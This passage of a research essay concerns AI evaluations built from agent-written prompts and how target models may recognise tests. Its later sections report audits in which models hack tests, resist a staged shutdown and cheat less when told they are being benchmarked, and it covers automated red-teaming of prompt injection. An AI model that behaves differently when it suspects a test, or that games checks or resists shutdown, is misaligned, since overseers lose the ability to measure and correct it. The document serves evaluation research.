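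The rankings were therefore similar but not the same. A simpler way to save money is to draw 20 prompts at random from the old benchmark. With the best of the older scoring methods that Chen and colleagues tried, this gave 0.51, 0.65 and 0.44 on the three benchmarks. MT2IE did better on all three, though only slightly on T2I-CompBench, and its results were steadier. But it used both a newer judge and new prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from each.

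Agreement of this kind is good evidence that a short test captures much of what a long one measures, but not that it has wider coverage. A test that found important failures the old benchmark missed might well produce a different ranking, and a perfect match could mean the new prompts added nothing.

The old ranking may also be wrong. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports GenEval scores "for reference only" because of a substantial gap between them and human preferences. For *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval's automatic scorer had marked as failures and judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 also makes mistakes, and nobody rechecked the pictures that had passed. Still, a new test that agreed perfectly with GenEval would presumably reproduce many of the scorer's errors.

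Agreement also depends on which models are in the ranking. The eight models in Chen and colleagues' ranking date from 2022 to 2024 and range from weak to fairly strong for that time. Today's leading models can be much closer together. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), human experts gave the second and third of 18 models average scores of 8.71 and 8.63 out of 10. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) ranks 12 image models on newly generated prompts. Its ranking was largely stable after 250 rounds of comparisons, and most of the later changes involved closely matched models. Twenty prompts might be enough to tell Flux from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but they are unlikely to separate two models that experts score almost equally.

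### When many prompts are one prompt reworded

The table of failure rates assumed independent prompts, but an agent's prompts often aren't independent, because an agent tends to repeat what has worked. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, described a comparison of two automated red-teaming tools. One collected 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282, yet in three of four comparisons the larger collection was less useful for training a model to resist new attacks. The researchers attributed this partly to repetition. Both tools checked for variety, but only in wording, and by the researchers' own measure both collections soon added little that was new. The tests were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

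Statisticians have a standard way of estimating what repetition costs. Suppose a test has *n* prompts in clusters of *m*, and each cluster consists of variations on one idea. Let *r* be the correlation between results within a cluster. If *r* is 0, knowing that the target failed on one prompt says nothing about the others in its cluster. If *r* is 1, they all pass or fail together. The variance of a cluster's average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent prompts, so the effective sample size is

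*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

This factor is called the design effect and comes from survey research. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish (1965) and notes that using the average cluster size works reasonably well when clusters differ in size.

If the 10,000 prompts in the violence example came in clusters of 50 with *r* = 0.3, the factor would be 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the prompts would carry about as much information as 640 independent ones. The margin of error on the 8% score would then be about two percentage points instead of half a point. The 0.3 is an assumption, but correlations of that size do occur. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. Those answers were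 to identical prompts, and answers to reworded prompts might be less correlated.

Repetition also makes a clean result much weaker evidence than it would be if all 10,000 prompts were independent. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 independent prompts is about 0.005%. With an effective sample size of 640, it is about 53%, though Kaur warns that using the effective sample size this way is only a rough approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between clusters, gives about 21%.

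The correction matters less when two models answer the same prompts, because a hard prompt is often hard for both and part of the effect cancels out. It doesn't work when an agent chooses each prompt based on the last result. Kaur counts a hundred such prompts as one trial, and the evaluator has to restart the agent with nothing carried over to get a second trial.

### Removing repeats and counting failures

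Adding prompts to existing clusters soon stops helping. With *r* = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Clusters | Prompts in each | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 637 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 651 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 4,545 |

Cutting each cluster from 50 prompts to five would reduce the cost of running the test by 90% and lose less than a third of the information. If the agent can come up with 2,000 new ideas, spending the savings on those would be even better.

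A program can easily find prompts that share most of their words, but recognizing the same idea in different words requires judging meaning. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a search benchmark that includes queries about kinds of AI mistakes, has a language model compare each proposed mistake with those already in the set. The model is instructed to reject a mistake if it only rewords an existing one or is a special case of it, and to reject it when in doubt. This keeps the set varied but can remove special cases that matter. A target that handles blood correctly in most cases might still fail on blood in snow, and a strict filter could delete the only prompt about it.

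Without a quota, an agent may write half its prompts about one topic, and that topic would then decide half the score. MT2IE's four starting prompts are a simple quota. A Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, has 300 questions in each of seven categories. But a quota can only balance topics that somebody has listed. It wouldn't add comic strips to the violence test if neither the agent nor the staff had thought of them. The 300 questions in a category could also still be rewordings of a few ideas.

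Evaluators can also count distinct kinds of failure instead of failing prompts. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides its search for failures in text models between new topics and variations on known failures. To decide where to look next, it adds a bonus to each option's failure rate so far, which shrinks as it explores that option. A language model then describes how each answer went wrong, and a clustering program groups failures by the question and the description of the error.

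For Llama 3.1 8B, existing benchmarks produced four clusters averaging 60 failures each, while ProbeLLM produced 19 averaging 13. Both add up to about 240 failures, so a plain count would have made the two tests look equally informative. But the clustering left between about a third and a half of ProbeLLM's failures outside any cluster, depending on the model tested.

Grouping by cause also makes the results easier to act on. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which tests AI agents, gives the example of a report that is missing, either because the calculation may have been too hard or because the agent may have stopped before saving the file. These causes need different fixes. To check a suspected cause, ProbeAgent writes new tasks that keep the cause but change the setting, then looks for the same mistake. From 1,244 failures with explanations, it produced 536 descriptions of kinds of failure. Neither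 number is a failure rate, and both would probably rise if the search ran longer.

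## How do the prompts agents write differ from the ones people write?

People send image generators and chatbots prompts that are terse, rambling, rude or hard to understand, as well as clear ones. An agent that writes a test produces a different mix, with more of the prompts it can easily write and judge. Even if every prompt is sensible and every label is correct, the set as a whole can contain too many of some kinds of request and too few of others.

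Prompts written by agents differ from those written by people for three reasons. The generator tends to reuse certain styles and subjects. Its training or instructions lead it to avoid some kinds of content. Later filters often keep only the items that the judge labels with high confidence.

### Habits of style and subject

*PromptMap* (Adamkiewicz, Romanowski and colleagues, 2025) built a library of about 12 million example prompts for people new to image generators. When the researchers simply asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for varied image captions, it repeated the same subjects. They therefore had GPT-4o list 160 general categories. Mistral then split these into subcategories, generated ideas for each one, and added locations and main subjects, while a program removed near-duplicates during the process.

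To measure variety, the team generated a picture from each of 50,000 prompts per source and had a vision-language model name each picture's main subject. Asking Mistral directly gave the fewest different subjects, but a generator's narrow range can be fixed. The step-by-step pipeline gave the most subjects, more even than DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people typed into the Stable Diffusion chat server.

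The prompts still differed in style. PromptMap's prompts averaged 17.2 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a standard deviation of 3.7, while the human prompts averaged 38.0 with a standard deviation of 22.3. Relative to the average, the human prompts varied in length almost three times as much. A test made from the synthetic prompts would contain few very long requests and few of the strings of keywords, such as "4k" or an artist's name, that Stable Diffusion users often add.

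Models that play the user in a conversation show similar patterns. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users in conversations about coding and writing. The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with AI assistants. A language model inferred each person's goal, and 24 simulated users then pursued the same goals with an assistant. Another model described the user's behavior in each real or simulated conversation, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

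If *P*(*c*) and *Q*(*c*) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in cluster *c*, and *M*(*c*) is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*c*) log(*Q*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)).

The score is 0 when the shares are identical and rises as they differ more. Between two groups of real users with similar goals, it was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The closest simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246, almost nine times the real-user score. For writing, the lowest simulator score was 0.411, from a model whose training data overlapped with the test conversations.

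Gemini's simulated coders rarely sent the terse messages and blunt orders that real coders did, and they added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Bigger models weren't reliably more realistic. In a preliminary experiment on writing, a small Qwen model was closer to real users before it was trained as an assistant than after, so assistant training may cause part of the gap.

The way agents write prompts can raise a target's score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The target, a customer-service system running on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1.0% and 49.0% when GPT-4o played the customer.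 Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, so the target had less need to ask for them.

Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing rather than realism, because the models struggled with complex instructions. The people in the study were also playing a part, so real customers may differ from the simulators in other ways.

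A target's success rate can also depend on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a difference of nearly nine points between runs with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and runs with Sonnet 4.5.

### Content the generator avoids

PromptMap also measures the second cause. A detector flagged 538 per 10,000 synthetic prompts as sexual or otherwise unsafe, compared with 4,357 per 10,000 human prompts in DiffusionDB. A later passage in the paper swaps the two figures and gives them per 100,000, while still describing the synthetic set as cleaner. The swap is evidently a mistake, but it is unclear which denominator is correct. The detector would have flagged more than two in five human prompts if the figures are per 10,000, but only about one in 23 if they are per 100,000. In either case, it flagged human prompts about eight times as often as synthetic ones.

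Adamkiewicz and colleagues told Mistral not to write unsafe prompts, so this ratio doesn't show how often it would write them without that instruction. They also removed from the final library whatever the detector flagged, which makes sense for a product aimed at beginners. Perez and colleagues' 2022 experiment comes closer to testing a model's own tendencies, because their untrained question-writer had no such rule. It still wrote offensive questions far less often than the paid human adversaries did.

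In a safety evaluation, the agent has to write prompts that its training may discourage. It might refuse, or it might write "a tense battlefield scene with visible injuries" where a person would ask for something much cruder. A milder prompt could raise or lower the score. The model being tested may be less likely to draw gore in response, but the prompt is also more likely to get past a filter for crude words.

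### Keeping only what the judge is sure about

Suppose half the prompts people send are plain and half are ambiguous. The target fails on 2% of the plain ones and 10% of the ambiguous ones, so its true failure rate is 6%. The agent keeps a prompt only if the judge gives one label a high enough probability, which happens for 95% of the plain prompts and 40% of the ambiguous ones.

Out of 10,000 prompts, 4,750 plain and 2,000 ambiguous ones remain. If the judge's confidence is unrelated to whether the target fails within each kind of prompt, the target fails on 95 of the remaining plain prompts and 200 of the ambiguous ones. That is 295 failures in 6,750 prompts, or about 4.4%. This score would be more than a quarter too low even if every label were correct.

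Now suppose the agent uses the survivors as examples for a second set, writes new prompts in the same proportions and filters them in the same way:

| | Plain | Ambiguous | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people send | 50% | 50% | 6.0% |
| After one round | 70.4% | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| After two rounds | 84.9% | 15.1% | 3.2% |
| After three rounds | 93.1% | 6.9% | 2.6% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of ambiguous to plain prompts by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, so the score approaches 2%, which is the failure rate on plain prompts alone. Someone who saw the score fall from version to version might conclude that the target was improving.

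The filter can also reverse the ranking of two targets. A second target that fails on 4.5% of plain prompts and 5.5% of ambiguous ones has a true failure rate of 5%, lower than the first target's 6%. After one round of filtering, its measured failure rate is 4.8%, and it looks worse than the first target.

Some test builders apply such a filter in their instructions to the model that writes the prompts. *InfiHall-Bench* (2026), which tests whether image models draw what the prompt describes, had a language model write its prompts. It asked for "diverse, visually grounded, and image-verifiable prompts" with common objects and familiar scenes, and ruled out rare concepts and unnatural situations. These rules are reasonable for a test of basic errors, because researchers learn little from a disputed item. But plenty of people ask image generators for unnatural situations, and the score doesn't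 cover those requests.

There is evidence that automatic scorers do worse on prompts people write than on prompts models write. For *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 user prompts from DiffusionDB and had GPT-4 write 2,000 more from templates, each aimed at a skill such as counting or rendering text. Twenty image models generated the images, and people rated how well each image matched its prompt. The team then compared automatic scores with the human ratings on 500 held-out prompts from each source.

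The best scorer's rank correlation with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.769 on the synthetic prompts and 0.630 on the real ones. All ten combinations of scoring method and model did better on the synthetic prompts. The scorers split a prompt into elements and check each one. The best scorer's accuracy on single elements differed by less than four points between the two sources. Even when people did the checking, the average of their marks matched the overall ratings less well on real prompts (0.689) than on synthetic ones (0.784). Real prompts seem harder to reduce to a checklist, and some are hard to understand. Han and colleagues gave their raters a way to mark prompts without a clear meaning.

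A judge that filters for agreement or confidence would therefore probably discard more real prompts than synthetic ones. These models are old, and the gap may be smaller for newer ones. Correlations also depend on how widely the ratings are spread, which may differ between the two sources.

Filtering can make a test's labels more accurate without making the test much easier for people. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) generated pairs of customer-service conversations, using instructions meant to make one conversation better than the other. Two judge models then removed pairs in which they didn't prefer the intended one. On a sample of 150 pairs, this removed 31% and raised the share of labels that matched a human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. People's average confidence in their own choices rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the remaining pairs were hardly easier for them.

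The benefit came almost entirely from the first judge. Only 14 of the 36 pairs it rejected had correct labels, so it mostly removed errors. The second judge rejected ten pairs, and eight of them had correct labels, about the same share as among the pairs that survived. A second filter of this kind removes good items and barely improves the accuracy of the labels. The study also can't show whether the conversations resembled real ones, since models produced all of them.

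*Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous data-science tasks, has the same limitation. Its developers checked whether models from other families agreed with the decisions about which items to keep. The paper acknowledges that this can't rule out earlier influence from Claude, which helped write the candidates. If several models approve of an item, models in general can probably understand it, but people might never send anything like it.

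### One safety system, three sources of prompts

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) compares results from three sources of prompts on the same safety system. In that system, the chat model could refuse a request, classifiers could block the prompt, and further checks could block the finished image.

The first source was outside testers who tried to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into a repeatable test. For the second, OpenAI generated thousands of synthetic conversations from its own content rules, covering each part of the rules. The third was a set of text prompts meant to reflect real-world use. "Not unsafe" is the share of cases in which the system produced nothing that broke the rules. "Not over-refused" is the share of acceptable requests that it didn't refuse. With all three layers on, the scores were:

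| Source of prompts | Not unsafe | Not over-refused |
|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.932 | 0.993 |

OpenAI notes that the results for the two red-teaming sets (the first two rows) are similar, which makes it more confident that its policies work consistently. In the real-world cases (the third row), the system produced something unsafe 6.8% of the time, more than twice as often as in either red-teaming set. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of acceptable requests, compared with 14.4% and 17.0% in the red-teaming sets.

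The effect of the chat model's refusals also depended on the source of the prompts. On the automated set, turning refusals on reduced unsafe results by 0.6 percentage points and increased wrong refusals by 6.9 points. On the real-world set, each figure changed by only 0.3 points. A team that saw only the automated results might have tried to fix a trade-off that barely affects ordinary users.

The two red-teaming sets differ more than their totals suggest. In the category for violent, abusive or hateful images, with the blocking layers on but the chat model's refusals off, 8.6% of 1,266 human examples got an unsafe result, compared with 4.1% of 1,627 automated ones. For erotic content, the figures were 2.9% and 1.0%. The automated set had the higher rate for illicit instructions, but the human set had only 25 examples in that category.

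The comparison suggests that a synthetic red-teaming set can give totals close to those of a human-written one, but that neither can replace realistic prompts. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from who wrote the prompts, because the sets also differ in purpose and difficulty. The outside testers were trying to get past the safeguards, the automated set was meant to cover the rules, and the real-world set was meant to resemble normal use. The acceptable requests in the red-teaming sets may have been closer to breaking the rules. An automatic grader also scored at least some of the results, and its errors may vary with the source of the prompts. To isolate the effect of authorship, an evaluator would have to give people and an agent the same brief and have one group of people label the results from both.

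OpenAI's 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports results on prompts that the company designed to break its rules. Like the card for version 2.5, it warns that these results don't represent ordinary traffic.

### How far wording alone can move a score

The three sets differed in what they requested as well as in wording. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the wording. Their tool, BenchDrift, uses a language model to reword a problem by, for example, making it more polite, reordering its paragraphs or setting it in an artist's studio. A second model discards any version that no longer has the original answer. The model being tested answers the rest, and a third model marks its answers. They tested eight models on 500 problems from each of three text benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge, with about 20 rewordings per problem.

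In the best case, a problem counts as correct if the model being tested gets any wording right, and in the worst case, only if it gets every wording right. The average gap between the two scores was 74.7 percentage points. On grade-school maths, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

Phi-4's worst-case score of 38% doesn't mean that some other style of wording would have cut its score that far. A model that got each wording right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems. The results for single kinds of rewording are more useful for judging drift. Across all the models and benchmarks, changing whitespace turned 11.7% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. The most damaging rewordings were largely the same across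 models. If a generator often uses one of those styles, most targets will score lower, and strong models will tend to lose more than weak ones because they have more correct answers to lose.

Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the rewordings or the marking. When they tried other models in the supporting roles, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, but the ranking of the targets hardly changed. All these models could still miss the same errors. In the paper's example of the most damaging rewording, a sum about four books becomes a string of questions, and Phi-4 replies that there isn't enough information. If the rewording had dropped one of the measurements, Phi-4 would have been right and the checking model wrong. The size of the wording effect is therefore uncertain, and the study covers only text problems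 with a single correct answer.

### Measuring the gap

An evaluator who has some real prompts can test for drift by training a classifier to tell them from the agent's. The classifier is trained on part of each set and predicts the source of the rest. With equal numbers from each source, 50% accuracy means the classifier found no usable difference. Running the same test on two samples of human prompts shows what accuracy to expect when there is no drift.

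Mehri and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones, with 5,000 of each for every simulator. It identified the source correctly between 90.9% and 99.6% of the time. If a simple classifier can detect the difference, the model being tested might too, and it might then behave differently than it would with real users.

The classifier's accuracy doesn't translate directly into an error in the score. A classifier that sees only the kind of prompt can be right at most ½(1 + *D*) of the time, where *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets' shares of each kind. In the example with plain and ambiguous prompts, *D* is 0.204 after one round of filtering, which limits accuracy to 60%. The measured failure rate has by then fallen from 6% to 4.4%, a larger change than 60% accuracy might suggest. A classifier could also reach 99%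 because the agent always ends its prompts with a full stop, which may make no difference to the target.

To find out whether a difference matters, the evaluator can rank the agent's prompts by the classifier's score for how human they look, then compare failure rates at the two ends. If the tested model fails three times as often on the most human-looking prompts as on the least human-looking ones, the evaluation is probably missing failures because the agent's prompts differ from those people write.

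The result also depends on what data the classifier or other measure is applied to. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of the conversations instead of descriptions of the users' behaviour, the gap between real and simulated users looked small for every simulator. Both groups had discussed the same subjects, and their shared vocabulary hid the differences in how they behaved.

### Reducing drift

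The most direct remedy is to base the prompts on real material. In *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for research on detecting AI-generated images, a vision-language model describes each real photo in detail, a language model shortens the description to a prompt of about 35 to 50 words, and three or four image generators produce images from it. The generated images therefore cover much the same subjects as the real ones. But the prompts all follow the same rules, such as opening with the type of image and giving exact counts, so they don't sound like the requests people type.

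Mehri and colleagues' simulators had the same problem, since all of them worked from real users' goals and still behaved differently from the users. Seeding a generator with goals or subjects doesn't determine how it writes. An evaluator who cares how prompts are written has to use some prompts exactly as people wrote them, typos included, or vary them only slightly.

Prompts written by people have their own biases. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) says that people adapt their wording to the model they are using and mostly ask for things it can do, so prompts from an old image generator can be a poor guide to what people will ask of a new one. The paper uses social media posts instead, because people there have more reason to show off something new. Those posts probably contain a larger share of spectacular requests than everyday use does.

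Asking the generator to act more like a person may not help. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using what they had learned about real users. Some habits became more realistic, but their overall measure of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Mixing generators worked better for Mehri and colleagues. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation slightly reduced the divergence on coding, from 0.246 to 0.226, though pairing two simulators that behaved alike gave no improvement.

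Changing the filter can also help. When the judges rejected a pair, Chang and colleagues generated a new one for the same task and criterion, up to two more times. This raised the share of task and criterion combinations that reached the final set from 68.4% to 88.9%, so fewer topics disappeared just because the first attempt failed. An agent that works in rounds should also draw its examples from the original human prompts each time, rather than from the prompts that passed the last filter.

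The evaluator can also keep the discarded prompts and run a sample of them. In the worked example, 305 of the 3,250 prompts the filter removed would have led to a failure. That 9.4% failure rate is more than twice the rate among the prompts that stayed, so running even a few hundred discards would probably reveal the problem. People would have to label most of those results, since the judge's verdicts on them were uncertain.

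Finally, evaluators can report results separately for each source and kind of prompt, as OpenAI did in 2025. In the example, they would publish 2% for plain prompts and 10% for ambiguous ones, along with the number of prompts of each kind. Weighting the two rates equally, as in the original mix, gives the true 6% again if the ambiguous prompts that passed the filter are typical of those it removed. A company whose users send only one ambiguous prompt in five could use the same rates to calculate its own estimate, 3.6%.

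## Can the model under test tell that an agent wrote the test?

If the target recognises an agent's prompts as a test and answers them differently from how it would in ordinary use, changing the mix of prompts won't correct the score.

The size of the error depends on how often the target takes an item for a test and how much that changes its behaviour. Let *q* be the share of items it takes for tests, *f* its failure rate when it thinks a request is genuine, and *g* its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test. If the two groups of items are otherwise alike, the measured failure rate is

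(1 − *q*)*f* + *qg* = *f* − *q*(*f* − *g*).

Suppose the target in the violence example draws a forbidden picture for 2% of the prompts it recognises as tests and 8% of the others. If it recognises half of the agent's prompts, the score is 5%, and using ten times as many prompts doesn't change that. A target that is less careful when it recognises a test has a *g* above *f*, so its score is too high. For any one target and set of prompts, the error is in one direction, but the evaluator may not know which.

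The best evidence on this question comes from text, mostly from audits of chatbots and coding agents. It is reasonable to infer that it extends to image systems like the one in OpenAI's 2025 card, where a chat model reads each request and can refuse before an image is generated. The inference is weaker for a plain image generator, which has no written reasoning where it could consider whether a request is a test.

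### How Petri stages a test

Much of the evidence comes from Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 for finding misbehaviour in language models. One model, the auditor, receives a short "seed" instruction, for example to check whether a coding assistant will tamper with tests that the user told it to leave alone. The auditor invents a scenario, writes the user's messages to the model under test (the target) and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. If the target opens a file, the auditor writes the file's contents. A judge model then scores the transcript for a list of behaviours by the target, including deceiving the user and saying that the situation looks like a test.

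The auditor can reveal in many ways that the scenario is a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish clues in the environment from clues in the task. Clues in the environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool whose results contradict each other, can usually be removed by an evaluator. But clues in the task, such as unusual powers or conflicting goals, are often the point of the test. A request for gore is also a clue in the task, even if the agent words it naturally, because safety tests are full of such requests.

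Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) introduced a realism classifier, a model that checks what the auditor is about to send and returns it for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Anthropic tried it on ten targets, with two auditors and three judges. For Claude models, the classifier alone reduced the rate of stated suspicion by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the seeds, mainly to add concrete detail, reduced it by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a target that voiced suspicion in 20% of transcripts would do so in about 10.5% with both changes.

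Most kinds of misbehaviour stayed about as common as before, but several targets took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and found that the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane material, and that some targets missed or ignored them. A more realistic test can therefore produce a better score just because the target missed the opportunity to misbehave.

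### The realism win rate

A target model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore had a judge model read pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and pick the one that looked more real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell audits from real use.

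Their main audits tested for reward hacking, getting credit for a task without really doing it. In each of five scenarios, the target had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test contained a condition that no fix could satisfy. The auditor could copy or adapt real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases instead of inventing its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge, and the real transcripts came from Kissane's use of Claude Code, a coding agent. The real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, with 50 audits per condition.

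The share of audits in which the target hacked the tests did not change significantly. This is some evidence that Sonnet 4.5 behaved the same however real the test looked, but 50 audits are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. If about half of them contained a hack, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be ten percentage points. Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, hacked slightly more in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were again wide.

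Real materials helped much less when the scenario looked like a test. In one scenario, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent it. Even with real materials, the scenario's win rate against a mixed set of real transcripts stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewrite raised it only to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues also found that the judge rated real but harmful conversations as less realistic than harmless ones. A target could likewise take a real user's request for gore to be a test.

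More realistic prompts did little to improve whole conversations. In a companion experiment on whether the target flatters people, the auditor could call on a language model that imitated real users' messages. The win rate rose from 23% to 47% for the opening message but did not improve for full transcripts. The judge still objected to the harmful subject matter and to how neatly the story developed. Better wording might help image tests more, since they often consist of single prompts, but these experiments did not test that.

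### Spending more computation on realism

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the target help to disguise its own test. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of its next move. A copy of the target explains what would make each draft look more like real use, the auditor revises it, and another copy of the target picks the better version. After two rounds of this, the four surviving drafts compete in a knockout. The results for up to 149 seeds were:

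| Target | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Copies of the target also judged these win rates, so the method partly optimises the measure that scores it.

The more realistic audits were also longer, less blunt and more gradual, so the last column does not necessarily show that the three targets hid bad behaviour from tests they recognised. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests when the ordinary audits announced the harm openly, but went along with them when the realistic audits buried them in routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits never set up the situations that triggered them. Some audits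 also strayed from their instructions. On a smaller set of 50 seeds, GPT-5.5's average score for keeping to the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computation to run longer audits, which had 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several attempts. The worst attempt in each audit showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did, but the transcripts were less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic attempts had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend the longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, and critique refinement for evaluators who worry that the target is gaming the test.

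In coding tests, running the target inside software that developers really use, such as Claude Code, raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Adding critique refinement gave the highest rate for every target. Basing the audits on 50 real coding tasks removed most of the clues in the task, but no single method reached 20% for either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, because the auditor's imitation of a working computer still revealed that it was a test.

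### A judge that prefers the second transcript

The realism win rate can depend on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. Menon, working in a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, had models compare ten Petri transcripts with ten real ones and showed each pair in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 picked the audit as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. In one case, Sonnet described a transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research when it came second.

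Showing every pair in both orders makes comparisons fairer but doesn't remove the error. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in a share *b* of pairs and is right in all the others. It picks the audit in a share *b* of pairs when the audit comes second and never when it comes first, so the audit's balanced win rate, averaged over both orders, is *b*/2. A difference of 30 to 43 points between the orders would then produce a win rate of 15% to 22% for audits whose content never fooled the judge. For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 3.5% to 4.5%, and Menon measured balanced win rates of only 4.4% to 7%.

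When scoring transcripts one at a time, both judges gave every audit a lower average realism score than every real transcript, which implies a win rate of 0%. Sonnet's balanced win rates on the same material were much higher, at 28% to 45%.

Menon then made new audits with Kissane and colleagues' real materials. Sonnet 4.5 again preferred whichever transcript came second, but in a pilot of 50 comparisons Opus 4.5 never mistook an audit for real use, even when the audit came second. These audits involved shutdown and tampering with monitoring, which look more suspicious than fixing a bug. Still, the 32.8% in the reward-hacking audits is a result for one judge, and a stronger model might have recognised far more of those audits. The improvement from 4.6% is more reliable than the 32.8% itself, because the same judge assessed both conditions.

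It is also unclear how well any such comparison reflects a target's awareness in the middle of a task, when nobody has told it to look for a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated suspicion as a lower bound on awareness and the ability to pick out tests on request as closer to an upper bound. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that checking any measure of awareness requires deployment data, which a developer doesn't have for an unreleased model.

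### Noticing a test and acting on it

By late 2026, the leading models were noticing tests very often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, so *q* could be well below 96%. The figure also gives no information about the difference between *f* and *g*.

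Anthropic's system card for the model comes closer to measuring an effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored the evidence. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the published scores are too low or too high.

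To measure the effect, researchers have to change what the target believes while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment on one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, the Fable 5.1 result would have been a large underestimate of the effect on Fable 5.2.

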